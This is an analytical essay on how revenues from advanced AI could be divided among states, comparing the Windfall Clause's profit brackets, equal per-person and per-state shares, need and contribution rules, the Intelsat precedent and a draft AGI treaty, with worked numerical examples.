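# Formulas for dividing advanced AI revenues among states

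## The money to be divided and the states that would share it

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) promise to share its economic gains among countries. They rely on a forecast that AI systems able to do most paid work could earn enough to change the incomes of whole nations. Without an agreement to share it, the money would go mainly to a few companies, their shareholders and the governments that tax them. Once the sum to be shared and the list of eligible states are settled, an agreement must also set each state's share.

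An allocation formula is a rule for dividing AI revenues among states. Writing on sharing AI wealth has mostly dealt with an earlier step, collecting the money. That step also affects the division, because it determines how much money there is, when it becomes available and which states would share it.

### Two ways a pot could arise

States might own the developer themselves. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. States would join by treaty. Each would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to block anyone outside the consortium from training an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power, so that only the consortium could build the most advanced models.

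In return, members would receive benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to begin with scientific results such as medical breakthroughs. Sharing a result with one more country costs almost nothing, so no formula is needed to divide it. Money does need one, because a dollar paid to one state cannot also go to another. Later, general-purpose systems could automate a large part of the work that people now do, and Hausenloy and colleagues write that the profits "will necessitate equitable economic distribution". They do not define "equitable", which could mean the same sum for every member, the same sum for every person, or a return in proportion to what each member paid in. An AI project modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation for communications satellites, would use the last of these. They also imagine member states deploying the systems, in which case the profits might go first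 to national companies and treasuries. The consortium would then have to collect the money before sharing it, and the proposal does not explain how.

The other possibility leaves AI in private hands and has firms pay into a common fund. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known version, a contract in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. Such a fund has no treaty members. *The Windfall Clause* treats worldwide distribution as the sensible default, though it accepts that political realities might narrow it. Many more states could therefore have a claim than would belong to a consortium, including states that have contributed nothing and given nothing up.

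### Revenue, profit and the pot

Forecasts of AI wealth often quote revenue, which is what customers pay. Profit is what remains after costs. The pot, the money available to share in a year, is smaller still because it also excludes what the earner reinvests.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how far apart these figures can be. It listed its shares in November 2026, and its prospectus made its accounts public. Revenue grew by almost half in one quarter, from $11.56 billion in April to June to $16.96 billion in July to September, as Financial Express reported in *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Over the same two quarters, an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total near $18.8 billion, compared with revenue of $33.24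 billion.

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate would total about $67.8 billion. Revenue is growing fast, so the company may well cover these commitments, but a common fund with a claim on its profits would have received nothing from the third quarter.

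What a company would owe also depends on how profit is measured. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, roughly three times its revenue. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) attributes a substantial portion of its losses to changes in the fair value of convertible notes and derivative liabilities, which are non-cash charges. O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income taxes, which is calculated after such charges are deducted. A company could thus have a healthy business and still owe a windfall fund nothing in a year when its own securities had soared in value. O'Keefe and colleagues note that accounting methods need further discussion, mainly so that the clause does not punish firms for prudent reinvestment. Non-cash charges like Anthropic's may be a second reason for that discussion.

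Money raised from investors does not help either. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. Such capital goes into building, and a market value reflects investors' hopes for profits that may be many years off.

An international developer would also have to pay for its data centres and its next systems before it had anything to share. Under the MAGIC proposal, the laboratory would stop building whenever it could not show that its models were safe. A developer run on that principle might have nothing to share for years.

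### The windfall function

The Windfall Clause sets the amount to be divided using a schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues call the windfall function. It works much like a progressive income tax. The function expresses a firm's annual profit, including its subsidiaries' profits, as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. That share falls into one of four brackets, and each bracket's rate applies only to the profit inside it.

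The table gives the brackets, with dollar amounts that take world output as a round $120 trillion a year.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the bracket | Profit in dollars | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | up to $120 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | about $2.17 trillion |
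| 10% to 100% | 50% | above $12 trillion | (no practical limit) |

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the schedule with a firm that makes a profit of $5 trillion, in 2010 dollars, in 2060, when they put world output at $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It pays 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. They chose $5 trillion for ease of illustration and do not claim that it is likely.

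Because the brackets move with the world economy, the same profit brings in more when the world economy is smaller. A $5 trillion profit against world output of $120 trillion would bring in about $771 billion (ignoring the difference in price levels). This is deliberate, because the clause is meant to capture profits that are enormous relative to the world economy, and a sum that looks like a windfall today might look ordinary after decades of rapid growth.

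In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues found one company with profits above 0.1% of world output, the Saudi state oil producer Aramco. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, stood at about 0.06%. With world output at $120 trillion, the line is now a pre-tax profit of $120 billion. Anthropic falls well short, since even its revenue would be below that over a full year at the third-quarter pace. But the 2020 finding is probably out of date, because established technology companies may have crossed the line. Apple's profit needed to grow by two-thirds relative to the world economy, which does not seem like much over the eight years since 2018.

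A firm with a profit of $200 billion would add little to the money to be divided. It would owe 1% of $80 billion of that profit, or $800 million, to be spread over the whole world. O'Keefe and colleagues intend these early payments to be small. Their purpose is to get firms into the habit of paying, to produce evidence in court that the firm meant to be bound, and to give whoever distributes the money some practice while the stakes are low. Large payments begin when a firm's yearly profit reaches 1% of world output, or $1.2 trillion. That is more than the value of all Anthropic's outstanding shares at the offer price.

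The schedule applies to each firm separately, so the total depends on how many firms share the profit. If AI profits total $5.4 trillion a year and one company earns them all, the fund receives about $851 billion. If five companies earn $1.08 trillion each, every one of them stays below the 1% line and the fund receives $48 billion, about an eighteenth as much. A competitive AI industry might therefore produce great wealth but leave states with very little to divide, at least under this schedule.

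A company would sign chiefly because the promise costs little while the windfall remains unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments have a present value of about $64.9 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them costs about $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million on the same price basis. The low expected cost also supports the legal case for signing. Directors of an American company must act in its interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its cost at signing, as it would judge stock options that later turn out to be worth billions. They add that a firm has less reason to make the promise once it can see a windfall coming,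 because the promise then becomes expensive.

The government of the country where the profits arise can tax them without waiting for any formula. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the proceeds would go overwhelmingly to that country's own citizens. They see this as a main reason for having the clause, since a private contract can send money across borders. But the contract cannot prevent the tax, and a firm facing both might pay too much. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest that the clause could release a firm from its obligation if the combined burden passed some reasonable threshold. A host government could then reduce the money available to other states by raising its own corporate tax, and it would have an obvious motive to do so.

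### Whether the money comes too late

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause pays out only after one company has gained extreme economic power. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* (2024), they argue that a legal promise may be worth little by then, because a firm whose profits exceed 1% of world output would have the means to overturn, evade or ignore it. The payments would also do nothing about the causes of the income inequality.

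They also expect that states would split, regulate or nationalise an AI monopoly before the clause produced much. The United States broke up the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s. Bell's profit would have reached the 0.1% threshold only if it had kept a quarter of its revenue. The British Crown eventually took over the East India Company. The two arguments conflict, since one relies on a company too strong for the law and the other on states strong enough to break it up. Either way, there would be little or no money to divide, so a defender of the clause has to hope for the narrow range of cases in which a firm is large enough to owe hundreds of billions but weak enough to be made to pay.

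In their critique, Huang and Manning wrongly state that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits. Under the schedule, it would owe 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of its profits. They therefore understate the donation about tenfold, though this error does not affect their point about timing.

Huang and Manning want "predistribution", meaning measures that spread the ability to earn from AI before the inequality appears. Their suggestions include international pools of computing power, investment in internet access where people lack it, AI tools that work in more languages, and wider ownership of AI companies, partly through public listings. Anthropic has now listed, and its listing shows how limited that last measure can be on its own. Anyone with savings and a brokerage account can buy the shares, but the seven co-founders control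 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal, and a listing provides nothing to people without savings or to their governments. Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may still be necessary, and present predistribution as a complement to it. They have since restated the case for acting early in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, an essay in Noema magazine.

The 2020 report came out before this critique, but O'Keefe and colleagues had considered much the same objection. They write that they designed the clause for a small set of unlikely futures in which one firm earns a windfall, and they expect other policies to deal with the rest. They also defend the late trigger by comparing the clause with a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies straight away and pay dividends to everyone. They count the fund's immediate start in its favour, and they concede that firms nearing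 a windfall might resist the clause more strongly than the fund. But they argue that buying meaningful stakes would be extremely expensive, that boards would fight it, and that obligations that fall due early cost a firm more in expectation, so companies might be more willing to agree to a clause that takes effect late.

This seems a fair answer to the charge that the clause is badly designed for its purpose. It is less convincing on enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues propose some safeguards, such as courts with wide jurisdiction and an ownership stake for the distributors, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the rule of law against one of the most powerful organisations in the world. The dispute is mostly about whether there will be any money to divide, and it leaves open how states should share it. But O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that people negotiate better before some are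 very rich and others resentful. The same must hold for states that do not yet know which of them will host the winning firm, which is a reason to settle the shares early.

### From the pot to the shares

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether all states should get equal shares, whether the money should be divided by population, and whether poorer states should get more, or get it sooner. They don't answer these questions and call for public debate.

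None of the three bodies sketched for handing out the money would divide it among states by formula. A Windfall Trust would have every living person as an equal beneficiary. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would make grants wherever they did the most good. An AI for Good Fund would pay for work by subject, with teams for fields such as health, the environment and infrastructure, each using AI to advance the United Nations' development goals. Governments appear in the sketches mainly as possible board members or as a source of improper pressure that the design has to keep out.

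The algebra is short. Let P be the pot, and let every participating state i have a score xᵢ, which is zero or more and comes from some stated indicator. The state then receives

Aᵢ = P × xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

where n is the number of participating states. The fraction is the state's share, and the shares always add up to one. All the disagreement lies in the choice of x.

- Equal per person: the score is the state's population.
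- Equal per state: every state scores one, whatever its size.
- Contribution rule: the score is what the state invested, or the size of its economy as a stand-in.
- Need rule: the score begins with population and rises as income per person falls.
- Hosting rule: the score is the amount of AI computing capacity on the state's territory, and a related rule counts sales to customers there.
- Mixture: each state's share is a weighted average of its shares under several of these rules.

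The choice of formula can matter more than almost anything else in the design. Take two hypothetical states, one with 90 million people and an average income of $2,000, the other with 10 million people and an average income of $50,000. The larger state gets 90% of the revenue under equal shares per person, 50% under equal shares per state and about 26% if the revenue is divided in proportion to economic size. A formula based on need would give it more than 90%.

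The sum in the formula runs over participating states only, so each member's share depends on which other states take part. When another state with a positive score joins, the share of each existing member falls by the same proportion, and they all receive less unless the newcomer increases the total to be divided. This is awkward for a consortium like MAGIC, because Hausenloy and colleagues want as many members as possible so that more states enforce the ban on outside development, which makes it work better.

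## Equal shares for every person

The simplest formula counts people. If Nᵢ is the population of state i, that state receives

Aᵢ = P × Nᵢ / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

Under this formula, each participating state receives the shared revenue divided by the combined population of all participating states, for each of its people. A state's wealth, technology and form of government do not affect this amount per person.

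The more people a new member has, the more it reduces the other members' shares. A state of 100 million people joining a group of 300 million would reduce every existing member's share by a quarter. Existing members of a consortium such as MAGIC would lose a good deal of their shares if it admitted Nigeria, but almost nothing if it admitted Iceland.

### Common inheritance

Supporters of equal shares usually start from how companies build AI. A language model learns from an enormous quantity of text, which people in many countries wrote over generations, using languages, mathematics and science that nobody now alive created. No state owns this knowledge, so the wealth that comes from it resembles an inheritance to which all eight billion people have an equal claim.

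The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public statement with more than 1,000 signatories, makes this case and calls for an unconditional income for everyone. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova asks whether the public could grant AI companies the broad copyright exemptions they want in exchange for a secure income. That would give people making the moral claim some bargaining power, but copyright law is national, so the states with the largest markets would have most of it.

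The argument that AI's benefits should be shared because AI rests on shared human knowledge seems to appeal to people outside the field. *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, which the Collective Intelligence Project ran with the Windfall Trust, an organisation that promotes a global dividend. Asked for the reason to share AI's benefits, 46% chose shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data that companies had used without consent. Compensation for lost jobs came first in the Middle East and North Africa, and narrowly in Europe. The respondents were internet users from an online panel, and two-thirds were under 35, so the figures are weak evidence about any one country.

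Some people who use the inheritance argument would share the money only within their own country. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Public should own half of big AI companies*, writes that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity" because humanity's knowledge produced it, but he proposes a fund for Americans. It would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. The fund would hold about $7 trillion and pay each American about $1,000 a year, according to Android Authority's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*. The same payout divided among everyone in the world would be a little over $40 each. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes a global fund because companies gathered their training data internationally. Nothing in the inheritance argument justifies paying only Americans, though Sanders could reply that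 Congress answers to American voters, which may explain the limit.

Part of the argument for equal shares favours particular states. The AI Pledge for Humanity refers to "discoveries we all funded" through research grants and public universities. But taxpayers in a fairly small number of rich countries probably paid for most of the research behind modern AI, and they could cite this as a reason for larger shares. The case for equal shares rests more securely on older knowledge, which nobody can trace to a particular government's spending. How much of the revenue that case covers is unclear. Capita's *The New Commons*, an essay in favour of an AI dividend, describes AI as "fuzzier territory", since the common property might be the AI itself, its products, the wealth they generate or portions of all of these.

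### Steiner's Global Fund

The philosopher Hillel Steiner made a more exact argument for equal shares long before anyone proposed an AI dividend. As a left-libertarian, he holds that people own themselves and the fruits of their labour but have equal claims to what nature provides. In *The Global Fund*, Steiner (2011) argues that because no one produced natural resources, by which he broadly means geographical sites, each person is entitled to an equal share of their value. States, as owners of the sites, would pay the fund a 100% tax on the sites' unimproved value, which is the market value minus whatever human effort has added. The fund would divide the proceeds equally.

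Nicolaus Tideman's *Efficient and Just Implementation of Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities* gives the corresponding formula for states. A nation's share is the world's annual rent from natural resources multiplied by the nation's share of world population. Suppose the rent is $10 trillion a year, and one country has 2% of the world's people but territory that yields 5% of the rent. Its people are entitled to $200 billion, but its territory yields $500 billion, so it owes $300 billion to countries with less than their share.

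AI does not fit this scheme easily. Steiner bases the equal claim on the fact that no one produced the resource, but engineers and investors produce AI. Tideman expressly excludes human talent and the value that human effort creates. Applied directly, the argument covers only AI's natural ingredients, such as the land under a data centre and the silicon in its chips, which are a small part of what customers pay for.

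The claim that every person is owed an equal share can be disputed even for natural resources. A contributor to a 2014 exchange on Norway's oil fund in Ethics & International Affairs held that particular communities already have special claims to their resources, and that these claims, though they may fall short of ownership, are a suitable starting point for disputes about profits. If Norwegians have a special claim to oil that none of them made, it is hard to deny one to the country whose engineers built an AI system.

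A defender of equal shares can reply by limiting the claim to rent, meaning what the builders earn beyond their costs and a normal return on their investment. Suppose a developer has invested $1 trillion. It takes in $600 billion a year and spends $350 billion on running costs and replacing worn-out equipment, leaving a profit of $250 billion. If investors could expect 10% a year from ventures of similar risk, $100 billion of that profit is a normal return and $150 billion is rent. The system could have been built without anyone receiving the $150 billion, so the builders' effort gives them a weaker claim to it than to the rest of the profit.

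The allowance for risk is easy to set too low. If four out of five developers fail, investors will put in money only when they expect the successful one to earn enough to cover the losses on the other four. Someone who examined only the successful developer's accounts would mistake much of that return for rent.

Another problem is that common inheritance explains why AI is valuable better than it explains why one company keeps so much of the value. Rival developers can train on much the same public text, so competition should pass the value of that text to customers through lower prices. A firm keeps a rent because it has something its rivals lack, perhaps scarce chips, an early lead, customers who find it hard to leave, or better engineers.

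Steiner's reasoning can fill part of this gap. Nobody produced the part of a rent that comes from luck or market position, so equal division is a reasonable default for it. The part that comes from better engineering still belongs to the builders. There is no reliable way to separate the two, so the case for equal shares applies to only an uncertain fraction of AI profits and is weaker than the case for sharing the value of land.

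Under both arguments, the claim also belongs to people, whether or not their governments sign anything. Steiner (2009) concludes in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* that each person is entitled to an unconditional initial grant of capital. Tideman considers what nations that accept equal rights should do while others refuse. His more demanding answer is that they must share the rent they control with everyone who is going without, including people in the nations that refuse. If participating states held half the world's population, this would halve the payment per person. A formula that counts only participants therefore departs from the principle behind it, though it gives governments a reason to join.

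### Proposals that count people

The Windfall Trust in the 2020 report is the plainest application of equal shares to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the trust pay out some of the money and invest some for future beneficiaries. They suggest setting up several trusts in different countries, so that money can stop flowing to any trust that a government seizes or corrupts. The trust might also buy the successful firm, and the purchase would return some of the money to the firm's investors.

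O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the beneficiaries would be all living people or only adults. Counting only adults would reduce the shares of countries with young populations. In the earlier example of two states with 90 million and 10 million people, suppose that adults make up half the population of the first and four-fifths of the second. The larger state's share would fall from 90% to about 85% if only adults counted.

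If everyone receives an equal share, each country's total is proportional to its population. O'Keefe and colleagues come closer to a rule for countries in a footnote on their grant-making fund, which suggests setting aside a fixed amount each year for projects in every country, possibly in proportion to population. Their reason is political, since grants chosen purely for effectiveness would go mostly to the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might object to receiving nothing.

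The organisation now called the Windfall Trust grew out of this idea. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the nonprofit began designing a fund in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share, and by late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate body. Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Trust, describes a global dividend paid regularly to individuals, perhaps from a sovereign wealth fund held for humanity. One of her models is Alaska's yearly payment to residents from oil revenue. Her global dividend would start with the poorest communities and spread as the money grew, so payments would not be equal at first.

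Yelizarova also thinks that firms could evade the original Windfall Clause. Her alternatives include ownership stakes in AI firms, taxes on gains from AI, and a levy that AI providers would impose, as a condition of access, on companies that automate much of their workforce. She acknowledges that public bodies would have to buy stakes before it was clear which firms would profit, that governments would have to coordinate their taxes, and that the levy would depend on rival AI companies acting together. For now, the organisation's work consists of publishing articles and essays on the economic transition, as Cheng describes it in its newsletter.

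*The Global Justice Platform* (Bothe, Chancel, Piketty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger plan that uses the same formula but does not draw on AI profits. Its Global Justice Fund would pay every country a dividend in proportion to its population, funded by taxes on the wealth and income of roughly the richest 1% of the world's people. In the first decade, most of this revenue would go into a World Sovereign Fund, whose investment income would gradually replace the taxes.

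The Global Justice Fund would raise and spend about 8% to 10% of world output a year until 2060, or €12 trillion to €14 trillion a year in the coming years, adjusted for price differences between countries. Development aid and the budgets of the main international organisations together come to less than 0.4% of world output. Under the Windfall Clause, a single firm with an AI profit of $5.4 trillion would owe about 0.7% of world output, less than a tenth of what the fund would raise.

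The dividend would peak at €1,900 per person between about 2030 and 2040. The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* allots about €850 of this to climate investment, €630 to health and €420 to education. This split is illustrative, and governments could vary it as long as they met targets for climate, health, education and reducing inequality.

None of the global taxes behind these figures exists. Bothe and colleagues expect fierce opposition in rich countries, and not only from the very rich, although they argue that the plan could work under certain conditions without the United States, China or both. Their work shows what equal shares could pay for if the sums were very large, but it offers little evidence that states would agree to them.

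### The same sum for every state

States could instead treat one another as equals, as they do in the United Nations General Assembly, where each has one vote. Each of the n participating states would then receive P/n.

If the revenue were divided equally among all 193 members of the United Nations, each would receive about 0.52%. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India about 1.45 billion, so the payment per Tuvaluan would be roughly 145,000 times the payment per Indian. Very small states still have an understandable interest in this rule. From a fund of $100 billion, Tuvalu would receive about $518 million under equal shares per state and about $120,000 under equal shares per person, which might not cover the cost of sending officials to the fund's meetings.

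Every state needs ministries and diplomats, so some costs of government do not shrink with population. Each state also decides separately whether to join a treaty. These are reasons to give every state a modest minimum payment, but they do not justify dividing all the revenue equally among states.

Equal shares per state would also reward countries for splitting up. A new country of 30,000 people would receive as much as India, and the two halves of a divided country would together collect almost twice what it had received before. Tideman believes that dissatisfied regions have a right to secede, perhaps if they have at least 30,000 people and a 60% majority in favour. Under the equal shares per person that he favours, a region that secedes takes its own people's portion and nobody else's payment changes.

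Equal treatment of states is easier to defend in voting than in dividing revenue. Bothe and colleagues would require regular budget decisions to have the support of 55% of countries, representing 60% of the world's population. With 193 members, 87 states could block a budget, and the 87 smallest contain well under 5% of the world's people. This rule gives small states considerable protection while still allowing the money to be divided by population.

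### Need, population growth and unequal contributions

People with equal claims can have very different needs. Sub-Saharan Africa spends about €209 per person a year on education, while North America and Oceania spend about €4,100, according to the Global Justice Project. Adding €420 to both figures would cut the ratio from about twenty to one to about seven to one but leave the gap in euros unchanged. The Global Justice Project concedes that its dividends are too small to provide equal access to education and health in the coming decades. Raising spending everywhere to the level of rich regions would cost around 30% to 35% of world output a year, before any climate investment.

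Several philosophers have therefore rejected equal division even for natural resources. Paula Casal, in *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (2011), proposes a tax like Steiner's but would give priority to the worse off when distributing the revenue. In *Natural Resources*, Chris Armstrong also argues against equal benefits, whether natural resources include only things like oil and water or also land. Many respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's survey gave common inheritance as their reason for sharing, but most preferred a method closer to a need rule. When money was short, 55% preferred to give more to fewer people in genuine need, and 64% would begin with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty.

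Supporters of equal shares reply that equal sums already do more for poor countries. The Global Justice Fund's dividends would average 8.8% of national output in Sub-Saharan Africa over the rest of the century and 2.2% in North America and Oceania. Supporters also argue that an inheritance is a right, and an heir does not have to prove hardship to receive it. The second reply would be strong if the equal claim covered all of the rent. It probably covers only part, so the remainder could be divided by need without taking anything that belongs equally to everyone.

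Population growth raises a different difficulty, because a state's share grows with its population. Suppose a fixed pot is divided between two states of 50 million people each, and only one doubles its population. Its share rises from a half to two-thirds, and every person in both states receives a third less. Tideman accepts that this imposes a cost on slower-growing nations. He would estimate the net cost of added population to the world and charge it to nations whose populations grow faster than average. The estimate would have to include the benefits of more people, such as more books, software and inventions.

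Tideman's remedy is coherent, but states would find it very hard to agree on the estimate, and the charge would fall mainly on poor countries, where populations are growing fastest. Basing shares on each state's population in a fixed year would be simpler, but it would deny a share to children born later, who are as much heirs as anyone. When payments are only a few dollars per person a year, neither correction seems worth the trouble. Payments would probably have to be much larger to affect how many children people have. They are more likely to lead governments to exaggerate their census figures.

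The last objection is that people did not contribute equally to the training data. Much of the text online is in English, and many people have never published anything. Tideman's own treatment of cities suggests unequal shares, since he holds that the extra land value created by a city's buildings and infrastructure belongs to its residents and not to the world. By the same reasoning, the value that writers and programmers add to AI would belong to them. A contribution to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* argues that title to a manufactured thing depends on title to the labour and natural resources that went into it. If companies used people's work without permission, their title to the resulting AI may be defective, but the grievance belongs to the people whose work they used.

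Alexander Brown's *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation* discusses a close parallel. The price of silicon depends partly on the technologies that purify and use it, and people contribute to those technologies unequally, which might entitle some of them to more of silicon's value. Brown offers two limited replies. People who never worked on a technology may have supported it indirectly by buying goods made with its help, and those who could not take part may have been unlucky. In the case of AI, a person who grew up without a school or an internet connection had little chance to add to the training data, and it would be harsh to reduce her share for that reason.

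The appeal to bad luck persuades only people who already think societies should compensate for it. A more practical reply is that living authors can seek payment directly. Licence fees for their work would count as costs to the developer, who would deduct them before any revenue was divided. The remaining revenue would depend more on the work of dead authors and on knowledge with no identifiable author, and the objection that contributions were unequal is much weaker there.

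## Shares by investment or economic size

If every person counts equally, a state that helps to pay for an international developer receives no more than a state of the same population that pays nothing. A contribution rule gives the investor a return. If Kᵢ is the amount that state i has invested, the state receives

Aᵢ = P × Kᵢ / (K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₙ)

and every invested dollar earns the same amount, whoever put it in.

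Supporters of dividing revenues by investment think it is fair, because investors could have used their money elsewhere and lose it if the project fails. They also argue that nobody would invest on other terms. If four projects in five fail and pay nothing, a state that invests $10 billion needs $55 billion from a success to expect a 10% gain.

The need for an incentive justifies paying investors a normal return plus an allowance for the chance of failure, but no more. Any case for letting them also keep the rent, meaning the profit above that amount, has to rest on fairness.

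### How Intelsat divided its revenue

Intelsat ran the satellites that carried much of the world's international telephone traffic and television. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964, and it remained an intergovernmental organisation until it was privatised in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a precedent because its members jointly built a technology that was profitable and strategically important. A member government could invest directly or name a telecommunications company to do so. The American investor was Comsat, a private company that Congress created partly to take on the financial risk, according to a US Senate report.

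The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the founding terms, under which each investor had a percentage quota that set its share of costs and ownership and its votes. The founders expected to spend $200 million, so the American quota of 60.1% meant a contribution of about $120 million. Negotiators had estimated the quotas from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American quota by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

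New members could together hold no more than 17%, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion to make room for them. Forethought reports that the American quota could therefore never fall below 50.5%. (A full 17% reduction from 60.1% would leave 49.9%, so the starting figure was probably nearer 61%.)

Quotas based on old traffic estimates could not reflect changes in who used the satellites. In 1969, governments negotiating a permanent treaty considered adjusting investment to match use every year, as the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) record. The treaty adopted this idea and came into force in 1973. Its text, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), sets each member's investment share equal to its percentage of all members' use.

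A companion Operating Agreement, put online by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), explains how this worked. On 1 March each year, Intelsat compared the charges members had owed for the previous six months. Members whose shares had risen then paid members whose shares had fallen, at a price based on the original cost of the assets minus depreciation and debts. No member could hold less than 0.05%, even if it never used a satellite. Under the initial capital ceiling of $500 million, this minimum stake cost at most $250,000.

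Intelsat used its revenue first for running costs and any working funds the board thought necessary. It then repaid part of the members' capital as the satellites wore out, settled with any members that had left, and used the balance to pay members for the use of their money. Members received repayments and returns in proportion to their investment shares. The board had to keep the rate of return as close as possible to the cost of money in world markets, with an allowance for risk, and it set customers' charges accordingly. Intelsat therefore paid its investors roughly a normal return. It is a good precedent for that part of an AI developer's profit, but it is much less useful for deciding who should receive rent, the profit above a normal return.

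Because Intelsat's investment shares followed use, members got back much of what they paid in charges. Suppose members pay $200 million in charges and running costs are $70 million. A member with 20% of the use pays $40 million and gets back 20% of the remaining $130 million, or $26 million. Its net cost is $14 million, or 20% of the running costs. If Intelsat doubled its charges, the same member would pay $80 million and get back $66 million, so its net cost would still be $14 million. Members whose use and investment matched therefore had little reason to fight over prices. Most of an AI developer's customers would be businesses and individuals, many of them in states that own none of it, so every price rise would move money from customers to owners.

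Intelsat charged users in every country the same rate for the same type of service. This may have helped poor countries more than their small investment shares did. When competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in developing countries too, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. Forethought gives this as one reason rich countries lost interest in keeping Intelsat under intergovernmental control.

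The American share fell a long way. The permanent treaty capped American votes at 40%, and by 1996 Comsat's investment share was 19%, still the largest of any member, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Intelsat had 139 member countries by then. Members that took over part of the American share had to pay for it, so the United States was compensated for the reduction.

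The formula leaves out some of what the owners earned. GAO cites an analysis that found they generally charged their customers large markups on Intelsat's services, on top of their return. Many of the owners were national telephone monopolies with influence over whether a rival could enter the market. An AI treaty could have the same weakness, because a government could resell the developer's services at home with a markup that would not count toward the shared revenue.

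### A draft treaty for AI

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this structure to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Profits would be shared in proportion to equity, which would be divided as the table shows.

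| Holder | Share of equity | How the holder gets it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | invests in proportion |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | invest in proportion |
| Later members, companies and individuals | 23% | buy it in stages |
| All states in good standing | 10% | receive it without paying |

A state is in good standing if it has not tried, without permission, to train an AI system using more than a set amount of computing, and has not attacked the members, including by cyberattack. States that lose this status lose their equity and all trade related to AI.

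Intelsat's permanent treaty based shares on measured use. Forethought's draft instead fixes the percentages first, and the founders then invest to match them. MacAskill proposes 52% for the United States because it is dominant in AI and would probably not join for much less. The draft would also place half of the project's computing capacity on American territory. Although the founders pay for their shares, the amount they pay does not explain the size of those shares. Japan, for example, has no evident way to increase its founder's share by offering more money.

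The investors who hold 90% of the equity also have to finance the 10% that is given away. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If these investors raised that sum in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay about $578 billion, or 58% of the cost, for 52% of the profit.

Half of the 10% is divided equally among states and half by population. The next table shows the result for a year in which the project distributes $1 trillion, assuming that all 193 members of the United Nations are in good standing and that the world population is 8.2 billion.

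| | Country of 10 million people | India (1.45 billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| From the half divided equally among states | $259 million | $259 million |
| From the half divided by population | $61 million | $8.84 billion |
| Total | $320 million | $9.10 billion |
| Share of all the profit | 0.03% | 0.91% |
| Amount per person | $32 | about $6 |

India has almost 18% of the world's people but would receive less than 1% of the money. The United States would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, although unlike India it would have paid for its equity. Tuvalu would receive roughly $26,000 per person, almost all of it from the half divided equally among states.

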